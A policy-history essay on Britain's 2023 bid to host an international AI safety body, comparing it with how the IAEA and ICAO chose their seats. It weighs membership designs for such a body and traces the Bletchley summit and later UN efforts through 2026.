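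At a meeting recorded in the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956), commissioner Willard Libby proposed New York as the agency's seat. The Commission then asked the State Department to seek a site in the United States, with Geneva as its second choice. The United States had the most nuclear expertise in the West but did not get the seat, and its diplomats had concluded that trying to stop Vienna was not worth the trouble.

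Fischer, in an official history of the IAEA, attributes the choice of Vienna mainly to geography and neutrality. The city lay on the border between the Western and Soviet spheres of influence, and both the United States and the Soviet Union could accept it. The founders also expected the agency to store large amounts of nuclear material, which made a neutral site attractive. The conference that approved the Statute in October 1956 passed a resolution in favour of Vienna, and the agency's first General Conference confirmed the choice a year later. The agency and Austria signed their headquarters agreement in December 1957.

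Austria had another motive, which Heinz Haymerle of its foreign ministry disclosed at a private lunch much later. He said that no country except Mexico had noticed when Nazi Germany annexed Austria before the war, and that the world would notice if it happened again with an international organization in the capital.

Austria's nuclear industry played no part in this. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* notes that the country has never had nuclear weapons and produces no nuclear power.

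### Why ICAO went to Montreal

Britain and the United States both wanted to host the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but the seat went to Canada, a country close to both. At the Chicago conference of 1944, some delegates supported an American seat and others a European one. Canada easily won the vote to host the organization in its first years. The vote on a permanent seat was tied until the delegate of Paraguay, who had left the room, came back and gave Canada a majority of 26 to 25, according to ICAO. Luxembourg's delegate had already left for Washington, so the Dutch asked for a postponement, and the conference agreed.

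The interim assembly settled the question in June 1946. According to a New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand, some members thought it improper to decide so soon. The majority went ahead with a secret ballot, in which Montreal received 27 votes, Paris 9, Geneva 4 and an unnamed city in China 1.

Delegates praised the Canadian authorities' hospitality to the interim organization in Montreal. Canada also belonged to the British Commonwealth and bordered the United States, so ICAO describes Montreal as a compromise between the rivals Britain and the United States. The city was close to New York, the planned site of the UN headquarters. Opponents argued that Europe was more central and would save members travel costs.

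Expertise counted for more in the choice of Montreal than in the choice of Vienna. Montreal was a centre of aviation, where Canadian Vickers had begun building flying boats in 1923, according to another of ICAO's historical pages. Even so, the United States, if available, was a more obvious place to look for engineers.

ICAO has stayed in Montreal. In 2013 Qatar offered to build it a new headquarters and pay for the move, according to the ICAO article in Kris Yotam's wiki. Qatar complained about Montreal's distance from Europe and Asia, its cold winters, Canadian taxes and slow visas. A separate proposal to hold ICAO's next triennial conference in Doha lost by 22 votes to 14, and Qatar withdrew its offer. A country that secures even a temporary seat has a good chance of keeping it, which gave Britain a reason to bid early.

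### Four premises for London

The British case has to be put together from speeches, interviews and briefings to the press. It had four premises:

1. Britain had leading AI companies and researchers.
2. An oversight body should be near the expertise it needs.
3. Britain could mediate between the United States and the European Union.
4. Britain could act quickly.

The unnamed minister who spoke to The Times in June 2023 based the case for London on the AI companies' presence in Britain. Sunak made a broader case to the BBC on 7 June, citing the number of companies, the investment and the quality of research. By these measures, he said, "other than the US there's no other democratic country that has that strength", a comparison that excluded China by covering only democracies.

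Even if Britain was third in the world, as Sunak said, it was far behind the leaders. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that British AI attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022. That was less than a third of the Chinese figure and less than a tenth of the American one. OpenAI had chosen London for its first office abroad, but its main business was in California. DeepMind, Britain's strongest claim to a frontier company, had belonged to Google since 2014. Its researchers worked in London, but Google could decide how much of the work stayed there and where the finished models would run.

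Another objection to the argument from expertise is that a body that had to be close to the leading companies would belong in San Francisco, where both OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters. Britain could reply that many governments would not want the body in the country that dominated the industry, and that London offered the best expertise outside it. Montreal won on roughly this argument. But the argument is weaker for London because its most important AI company was American-owned, so a government that feared American control might see little difference between London and San Francisco.

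How close the body must be to AI experts depends on its tasks. The IAEA is based in Austria, which runs no nuclear power stations, and its inspectors fly to those in other countries. A body that certified national regulators could recruit lawyers and auditors almost anywhere. A laboratory such as Blair and Hague's Sentinel would have a stronger reason to be in London, because it would compete with DeepMind for researchers, some of whom would not move abroad.

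Being near AI companies also has a drawback, since the local experts may work for the companies under inspection. Andrew Orlowski, a business columnist, made this complaint in UnHerd on 9 June 2023. He argued that Sunak and his advisers had no idea how to control generative AI and relied on "experts" who were either self-interested or poorly equipped, which he called "the wolves agreeing to regulate the sheep". He also mocked Britain, a pioneer of computing, for wanting to become the "chief junketeer". The complaint about company influence would apply to an agency in any city, but it is a reason not to treat nearby companies as purely an advantage.

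### Between Washington and Brussels

Before Sunak's trip to Washington, reports said he was pitching a British model of regulation that was less "draconian" than the EU's but stricter than anything in the United States. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* reported that he also presented a "mid-sized country" like Britain as a trusted place from which to control AI.

Britain could not mediate in talks it was not part of, and it had just missed an important meeting. American and EU officials met in Sweden in May 2023 to discuss AI rules and safeguards, and Bloomberg reported that Britain was not included. Critics told Bloomberg that Britain had lost influence by leaving the EU. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the blog Inforrm that the Americans and Europeans had set up three joint expert groups to carry out a shared plan for AI. He could not see what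 Britain would bring to them.

He also doubted that Britain's position was in the middle. The government's white paper relied on broad principles and could "hardly be considered stringent", and the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators it affected, had quickly pointed out shortcomings. Any country that wanted a lighter model than the EU's could look to Japan, which had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019. Britain's claim to be stricter than the United States became harder to defend on 30 October, when President Biden signed an executive order empowering the federal government to set security and privacy standards for new AI tools.

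Sanchez-Graells suspected a commercial motive too. One aim of the government's taskforce was to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, and a country trying to catch up with American and Chinese companies would benefit from helping to write the rules for them. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, which gave advance text of Sunak's London Tech Week speech, lends this some support. It includes both his line about the "geographical home" of regulation and a promise that ministers would promote Britain's technology sector all week.

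Sanchez-Graells concluded that the case for London "looks weak". Part of his article rests on a much more doubtful claim, that experts agreed the risk of AI wiping out humanity was close to zero. Dozens of experts had just signed a warning to the contrary. His criticism of Britain as a mediator does not depend on that claim and is convincing, but Britain could still have offered a meeting place. To host the IAEA, Austria had to be acceptable to both the Americans and the Soviets, but it did not have to design a nuclear policy halfway between theirs.

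### Acting quickly without a regulator

In the London Tech Week speech, Sunak said that Britain "must act – and act quickly" to remain one of the world's technology capitals. His government could cite some evidence of speed, having set up the taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release and announced a summit for the same year.

Britain wanted to host global AI regulation but had no AI regulator of its own, and the white paper did not plan one. The EU had begun its AI Act in 2021 and by November expected to complete it before the end of the year. Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI, said the government planned no AI legislation for the coming session of Parliament. Sunak had said a few days earlier that countries should not "be in a rush to regulate".

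On 2 November Sunak replied that a government first had to be able to test models and understand what they could do. He said Britain was ahead of any other country in developing the tools for this, and cited the funding for its new safety institute. This order of work is reasonable, and Blair and Hague had recommended the same one for Sentinel.

Britain's lack of an AI regulator weakened its claim to lead the writing of rules more than its offer to host the body. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency without having a nuclear power industry, which shows that a host does not need the industry, let alone a model law for it. But Sunak presented hosting and rule-writing together, as if the host country would naturally supply the rules that governments adopted there.

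Britain's ability to act quickly at home would also have helped little in founding an international organization, because other governments would have had to agree to the organization's powers and ratify its founding agreement. The IAEA's headquarters agreement was signed 21 months after Austria first asked for support, even though the favourite to host the agency hardly changed in that time. Britain could have opened a national laboratory in a few months and invited others to join, but it would have been a British body with foreign partners, at least until those partners received votes.

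### Objections from abroad and predictions of them

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, called Britain "late in the game" in 2023 and opposed a race over "who hosts what". He was not speaking for the European Commission or the EU's governments, and as a sponsor of the EU's rules he had an interest in other countries following them. His objection to a race would apply equally to a bid from Brussels.

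The evidence about France is weaker. A British official doubted that the French would accept British leadership. The official may have had good reasons, perhaps from conversations with French colleagues, but a British prediction does not show that France refused. France agreed to host a later summit in the series that Britain began, which suggests that it was willing to take part in a British initiative and also wanted to be a host itself.

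David Leslie, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, saw "headwinds" for the British plan. His remark, too, is an outside observer's forecast of how others would respond.

American officials avoided open disagreement. At Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that countries had to find global solutions together but that "we will compete as nations". She also announced an American safety institute in addition to the British one. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". British and American officials denied any tension, and one British official said the Americans had disclosed their plans months before.

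Raimondo did not mention where an international agency would be based, so her words are not evidence that the United States had rejected London, but they do suggest that it would not readily have given up a leading role. Britain had sought Biden's backing even for a two-day summit, and it would have needed far more support from him for a permanent organization with powers over American companies.

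Sunak answered doubts about British influence by pointing to his meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The meeting showed that the companies took him seriously, and their cooperation would have helped any agency that had to test their models. But only governments could have joined the agency, and the meeting did not commit the US, France or the EU to anything.

### An agency headquartered in Britain, 2025

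Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister in the Labour government, replied on 1 July 2025 to the parliamentarian who had asked about an international AI safety agency headquartered in Britain. In her answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she did not mention such an agency or say whether anyone had assessed the idea.

Clark wrote that Britain was committed to international cooperation on AI safety and security. Her main example of British leadership was the AI Security Institute, a national body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. It had one of the world's largest teams working on AI security, including recruits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it worked with the United States, Canada and other countries on good practice.

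The institute gave Britain several of the benefits a host might hope for, including skilled jobs, prestige and regular contact with foreign officials. The government could also set the institute's budget and tasks without asking other countries, which it could not have done with an international agency in London. Other governments had no vote in how the institute worked.

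## Which governments would belong

Unlike Britain's national institute, an international oversight body would have voting members, so its founders would first have to decide which governments to admit. The proposals of 2023 and the institutions that followed used three designs: a club of like-minded countries, a group of the states where companies build frontier AI, and a body open to every state.

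### Friends, makers or everyone

In June 2023, the British government said it expected to invite "like-minded countries" to its AI summit. Members of an oversight body limited to such countries would already trust one another and exchange secrets, so they could share test results that would be useful to an attacker. A small group can also agree quickly. But the body would exclude China, the main developer of AI after the United States. Its rules would not apply to Chinese companies, and its members would worry that restraint at home gave those companies an advantage.

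A developers' group admits the states where companies build frontier AI, whether or not those states are allies. Darren Jones's plan of April 2023 for Britain, Canada, the United States and, if possible, China came close to this. These governments have direct legal power over the companies, so a rule they agreed on could take effect without the consent of 190 others. The objection is that about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and they would have to accept rules written by two rivals and a few of their partners.

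Delegates at the summit kept asking where poorer countries fitted in. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak there, called this the question of "AI takers and AI makers". He told MPs a week after the summit that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and that all of them were in the United States, London or China. He had no answer to the delegates' question and listed it among the big questions the summit had left open, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

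A universal body gives every country a vote. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the case for it in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that a handful of countries or a few billionaires could not be left to decide the future of AI (Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). But Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, admitted in summer 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

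### The dispute over inviting China

In June 2023 Britain planned a selective group of countries, but by September it had invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation and argued that the government could not protect the British public from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading AI nations.

The best-known objector was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, who urged him shortly before the summit to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing regarded AI as a tool of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep its agreements. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak had acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

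Truss's second argument was a weak reason to exclude China from a two-day conference. Clifford confirmed to the committee that the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park was not a treaty and created no formal obligations, so China could have gained little by breaking it. Truss's argument would matter more for a permanent body with binding rules. Even then, it would support strict inspection at least as much as exclusion, since governments send inspectors to countries whose promises they do not trust.

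Her first argument is harder to answer. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may want international standards that permit this, and membership would let it help write them. The American delegate to the UN made the same point in 2026, when she refused to give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Aaron Bell, a committee member from Sunak's own Conservative Party, also supported the invitation, telling Clifford that he thought it sensible. But he was puzzled about how much of the summit China had joined. Some reports had suggested that the Chinese were absent on the second day, or had refused to sign an agreement on testing models.

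### Two meetings on the second day

Clifford said the organizers had planned two levels of access from early on. On the first day, China took a full part in discussions of the risks and how to reduce them. On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, which China attended. Sunak chaired another that day, which Clifford called the "like-mindeds-only" session, for the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and nine AI companies.

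The smaller meeting covered security tests of new models before release, which Clifford described as "quite intrusive". The larger one covered a shared report on the state of the science, to which every country could nominate experts. China therefore helped to assess the danger but had no part in the arrangement for testing Western models. Clifford said this caused no quarrel, because Britain had never intended to discuss the tests with China.

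His first reason was that the countries in Sunak's meeting shared values and had long cooperated on security. His second was that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western AI companies had none inside it, so the two groups of governments were responsible for separate sets of companies.

Bell pointed out at the hearing that this separation might not last, and he was right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone abroad could download. Clifford's argument about trust, which does not depend on who sells to whom, probably explains China's exclusion better. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks draw on what intelligence agencies know about such attacks, and Britain would not have shared that knowledge with Chinese officials even if Chinese chatbots had been on sale in London.

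Clifford did not think this left Chinese models unchecked. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China's existing rules for AI were much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a government that does not allow free speech has to control what a chatbot says. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, but that the two regimes' standards might move closer together. This is a little too comforting, because strict rules against criticizing the government are weak evidence that anyone is checking whether a model can help someone plan a biological attack.

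Including China also affected what the governments could agree. Clifford said they "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", but he thought it a huge step to have the second AI power taking part. The two meetings avoided the choice between a club and a wider body, because all the governments could agree on vague principles in one and friendly governments could do practical work in the other. A conference can hold separate meetings, but a permanent organization would have to write the two levels of membership into its founding agreement, and China would then have had to accept the lower one in a treaty.

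### Guterres and Xi on a UN body

On 12 June 2023, the day Sunak spoke of making Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, Guterres told reporters in New York that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, chaired by Cleverly on 18 July, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body. He named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC, which have very different powers, as possible models. He was sure every state should belong, but left open what the body would do.

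Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Under its principles, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. China opposed exclusive groups based on ideology and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

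The principles suited China's interests. The day before, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and two weeks later China would be shut out of Sunak's smaller meeting. China could expect support from many developing countries in a universal body with one vote for each state, but it would have no vote in a body limited to rich democracies. It has kept this position. In October 2026 it published a "Xiong'an Vision" that again favours rules centred on the UN and promises developing countries more cooperation on open-source AI, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. China's proposal could still be sound even if its reasons were selfish, and the countries it appealed to did have a grievance.

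An advisory body of 39 experts, which Guterres appointed on 26 October 2023, counted the states that took part in seven international AI initiatives. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that only seven states belonged to all of them and 119, about three-fifths of the UN's members, belonged to none. Mills gives the second figure as 118 and adds that most of these states are in the Global South.

The count leaves out the UN's own work. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so no state was entirely without a say. But the recommendation is not binding, and the governments of countries with the leading AI companies were doing their more practical work elsewhere. Britain preferred this partly because, according to Clifford, his team worried about relying on the UN's new advisory body, since such processes "traditionally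 take a long time".

### The panel and the Geneva dialogue

The advisory body published its final report in September 2024. It proposed, among other things, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but did not recommend founding an agency straight away. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026, more than two years after Guterres set up the advisory body. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Another 72 states did not vote.

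America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on such a matter. AP (2026) reported that Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian. Universal membership brings in disputes unrelated to a body's subject, in this case before the panel had met.

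The panel's members sit as individuals and do not represent their governments, so the United States could vote against the panel without depriving it of American scientists. The members, whom reviewers chose from more than 2,600 candidates, include two Americans and two Chinese. One of the two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had led the report that came out of the Bletchley summit. The panel's preliminary report appeared a week before the first governmental dialogue and warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

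The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The more than 4,000 participants included representatives of 170 countries, who plan to meet again in New York in 2027, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Guterres said that every country had a place in the discussions for the first time. The organizers stressed that developing countries took part as full participants, not observers.

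Governments' priorities differed from those of the people who had called for a watchdog in 2023. Organizations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). This is understandable, since most governments have no frontier company to restrain and many have too little AI to benefit from. Their ranking suggests that the members of a universal oversight body would soon press it to spend more on sharing AI than on checking it.

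Baerbock wanted governments to act without waiting for all 193 states. In Geneva she said that groups of countries could go ahead with their own safeguards, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate change and human rights. Because she led the UN General Assembly, to which all 193 states belong, this was a considerable concession to the other designs. Many international rules have begun this way, with a small group that others joined later.

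Agreement became harder in the autumn. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Russia proposed the draft, which supported the work of the panel and the dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so it was probably objecting to this text or its sponsor. Only 41 per cent of the UN's members voted for the draft, even though neither the panel nor the dialogue could impose obligations on anyone.

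### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

The United States opposes the universal design on principle. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called it a "significant overreach" of what the UN was entitled and able to do. Her government would instead support "like-minded nations working together" to encourage AI in line with their shared values, AP reported. She was referring to countries that wanted to develop AI faster, whereas Sunak had used the same phrase for countries that wanted to make it safe.

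Eight days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States at the AI summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series Britain began. He said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticized the UN dialogue by name, before it had met, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

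He argued that AI governance had to be local because it had to serve particular people. International bodies, he said, would either be symbolic or take away a country's right to decide for itself. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks would protect the leading companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. Those countries would do better to immediately buy the best technology, which in his view was American, and run it within their own borders under their own rules.

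Governments of developing countries had put capacity-building first, and Kratsios offered them loans, export programmes and technical volunteers, which was more concrete than anything the dialogue offered. He was less convincing on independence. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, describes how the US government used an export-control order in 2026 to take the most capable model of the American company Anthropic offline for everyone. Two weeks later it restored access for about a hundred institutions, all of them American. A country that owns its data centre and writes its own AI law can therefore still lose access to a model because of a US government decision.

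By June 2026 the United States had gathered 35 nations, including India, in an effort to build trusted supply chains for AI (PTI, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains*, 2026). The core of this effort is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that aims to counter China. At its summit that month, the American official Jacob Helberg urged governments to see AI as an opportunity and to avoid restrictive rules (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). India had sought a promise that Washington would not cut off its access to American AI (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026). Pax Silica brings together like-minded countries but does not oversee AI, and its members depend on the goodwill of the United States.

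The American rejection is less complete than Kratsios's sentence suggests. At the same summit, the United States signed the Delhi Declaration together with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, thought this noteworthy. Kratsios also told his audience that people would trust AI only if rules protected the public. The Trump administration accepts national rules and joint statements but rejects the authority of an international body over it.

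The United States has reason to object to a body with one vote for each state, because it would have about half of one per cent of the votes despite having far more AI than any other country. A board like the IAEA's, with lasting seats for the most advanced states, would reduce the imbalance, but it would not satisfy a government that rejects the body's authority altogether.

### How much computing each design would cover

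One test of a membership design is how much of the world's AI computing power lies in the member states. The calculation is simple:

coverage = sum of the members' shares of the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its records and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. The table gives ranges for the club and the developers' group because the result depends on how many of the other countries with large data centres would belong.

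| Design | US and China both in | US in, China out | China in, US out | Both out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded club | Not a like-minded club | 75–85% | Not a like-minded club | Up to 10% |
| Developers' group | 90–100% | 75–85% | 15–25% | Up to 10% |
| Universal body | 100% | 85% | 25% | 10% |

The share of the machines that a body could cover depends much less on its design than on whether the United States and China join. Without China, a body that included every other state would cover at most ten percentage points more than the United States alone. Without the United States, no design would cover more than a quarter of the machines, even if every other country joined. The plan for an agency in London therefore depended far more on US membership than on the outcome of the dispute over China.

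The figures are rough because Epoch AI's records covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. China may well have more than the records include, and companies have built a great deal since. The table counts machines by location, but American law also applies to American companies that run data centres abroad, so the effective American share is probably higher.

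A club that covered 85 per cent of the world's AI computing would not reduce the danger by the same proportion. A single non-member with the remaining 15 per cent would have far more chips than it needs to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and could train many frontier models without breaking the club's rules. This gap is serious for a body that aims to know about every dangerous model, but it matters less for one that aims to make the most widely used models safer.

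The ten countries in Sunak's smaller meeting have about 870 million inhabitants, little more than a tenth of the world's people. A body limited to them would cover most of the computing but leave out most of the people who have to live with the results. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population.

Accascina proposes a way to serve these people without giving them control. Britain and the United States already test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 UN member states should go without that assurance. The UN could start with a small testing unit, and the companies could extend their existing agreements to it. In return, the companies would get a certificate that buyers everywhere might trust.

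He admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but argues that nuclear oversight looked just as hopeless in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union held the technology. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because neither the IAEA nor the later Non-Proliferation Treaty opened the two powers' own weapons plants to inspectors. A voluntary testing unit would demand less, and companies might agree to it before their governments did. But after the American decision to withdraw Anthropic's model, it is doubtful that a company could promise foreigners lasting access on its own.

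### Seats for companies

The companies know more about frontier models than any government does, which is the main argument for giving them a place in the body. Britain needed their cooperation in 2023 because it had no law that could make them submit to tests. It invited nine developers to Sunak's meeting. Seven had already made voluntary promises to the White House, and the others were Mistral, a French company that publishes its models openly, and Elon Musk's X. All nine agreed to testing before release, but Clifford conceded to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

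Inviting companies to make promises is different from letting them vote on rules. A company with a vote would help decide how strictly inspectors treat it. Company votes would also upset the balance between states, because eight of the nine companies were American. If each had held a seat alongside the ten governments, the United States and its companies would have had nine of the nineteen votes.

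De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that international rules for AI will fall short unless the companies take an active part, but also that their lobbying already shapes the broad outlines of those rules. She accuses them of steering governments' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms. This claim about their motives is hard to prove. Clifford rejected the division between the two kinds of risk, and bias in AI systems was on the agenda at Bletchley Park. De Roucy-Rochegonde's more general warning still holds, because companies have influence without a formal seat and would have more with one.

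The UN tried company membership in July 2026, when it launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but has no power to regulate. Critics pointed out in an open letter that it had no members from universities or civil society. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that civil society groups were the first to hear from people harmed by AI. Executives are likely to hear of such cases later and have a reason to play them down.

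The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives votes to people outside government. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and each delegate votes separately. A similar AI body could seat a developer and a representative of the public beside each government. But most countries have no frontier developer to send, and nobody has the standing to speak for everyone who uses AI, as a trade union can for its members. A non-voting advisory committee of companies would provide most of the same expertise. Governments could consult it, and the companies' critics, before deciding on the rules.

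## What governments agreed instead in November 2023

The governments that met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 issued a declaration, agreed on a plan for testing new models, commissioned a scientific report and promised to meet again. Britain and the United States each announced a national institute to do the testing. The governments did not found an international oversight body, so they did not have to decide who would vote in one.

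### No new institution

The British government had ruled out founding an agency at the summit well before it began. Sunak told MPs in July that nobody was close to an IAEA for AI. In its introduction to the summit, the government said it wanted the event to be "complementary and not duplicative" of work elsewhere. In a notice of 4 September, the UK government (2023) promised "practical next steps" that would build on the UN, the G7 and other forums. Clifford put it more directly on 3 October, posting that the event was about international collaboration but not about setting up a new international institution for the risks of cutting-edge AI, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*.

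Ministers already had a national body in mind. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he wanted Britain's AI taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer" (*Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, 2023). Other governments could use the taskforce's findings or send it staff, but Britain would run it.

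Dowden also argued that governments had usually regulated new technologies after they were developed, but had to develop the rules for AI alongside the technology. Five weeks later, Sunak argued nearly the opposite.

### Sunak's case for a national institute

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, Sunak argued that governments had to test AI for safety too. Only the companies that built it were doing so, and competition gave them a reason to hurry. He said that only governments could properly assess dangers to national security, and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. Laws could wait, in his view, because nobody could write sensible ones for something they did not yet fully understand. He concluded that Britain should found an AI safety institute, which he called the first in the world.

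This is a good argument for public testing, but it does not show that the testers must work for a single country. The IAEA's authority also comes from nation states, which granted it by treaty. Secrecy is a better reason for a national institute, and it probably also kept China out of the talks on testing a week later.

Sunak proposed to other countries a joint statement on the nature of the risks and a panel of experts who would publish a report on the state of AI science. He took the idea for the panel from the IPCC. He did not mention the IAEA, which had featured in nearly every report of the British plans in June.

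In the speech, Sunak committed only Britain, which would found the institute and make its work available to the world. He called "a more international approach to safety" the ultimate goal but did not describe an organization to pursue it.

### What the declaration commits a government to

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the declaration on the first day of the summit, and New Zealand joined a year later. The British government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people failed to control them.

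The governments' promises were much weaker than their warning. They resolved to identify the risks that concerned them all, study these together and build "respective risk-based policies". Each country would therefore write its own policy, and the signatories expected these policies to differ with national circumstances and laws. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The governments encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities.

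The declaration refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". This wording left room for a new organization, but the signatories asked nobody to design one. They agreed on no budget, staff, secretariat or seat, and on no way of checking what a government had done. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024 but set no other date. A government could have signed the declaration and then done almost nothing without anyone being able to prove a breach.

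### The testing plan

On 2 November Sunak claimed four achievements in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023): the declaration, the expert report, a "landmark agreement" on testing, and further summits. The testing agreement sounds most like the beginnings of an inspectorate, because ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release.

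The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out looser terms. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in public testing. They also plan to share results, if they can do so safely, with other countries where a company will release the model. Each government accepts a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the models developed in its country, in line with its own law.

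If an American company developed a model and wanted to sell it in Britain, the United States would see that the model was tested and might share the results with the British government. Britain could still protect its citizens under its own law, but the agreement gave it no right to examine the model and did not oblige the company to delay the release after a bad result.

Delegates had discussed stronger measures. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several expected that governments would eventually have to give the companies' voluntary promises a legal basis. One suggestion was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until proven safe, and make it pass through "gates" before release. Other ideas were to test models early in their training, limit how often a system could fail or surprise its users, and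 require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### The American institute

That same week, on 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. GZERO Media (2023) reported that he had invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make companies working on advanced models notify the federal government and report on their safety tests. The British government, by contrast, had only the companies' promises.

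Raimondo announced an American institute at the summit on 1 November and said "we will compete as nations". The same day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American policy at the US embassy in London. *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023), an Associated Press report, credits Harris with announcing the institute, which would draw up standards for testing models. Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum" of AI's risks, while Sunak's summit concentrated on frontier AI. She attended the summit the next day and said that American action should be "inspiring and instructive to other nations".

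Some observers thought the United States had upstaged Britain, the summit's host. The think-tank director Anand Menon called the timing of the American announcements "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain led the field. According to Bloomberg, Harris spoke away from the summit to get more press attention, and her team was pleased with the coverage. GZERO Media thought Biden's order had drawn some attention away from Sunak, since it gave people more to study than the declaration did.

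British and American officials described the announcement as coordinated. The British official who said that London had known of the institute for months added that the two governments had planned for the news to coincide with the summit. British officials had denied a week before the summit that Harris's speech would overshadow it, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

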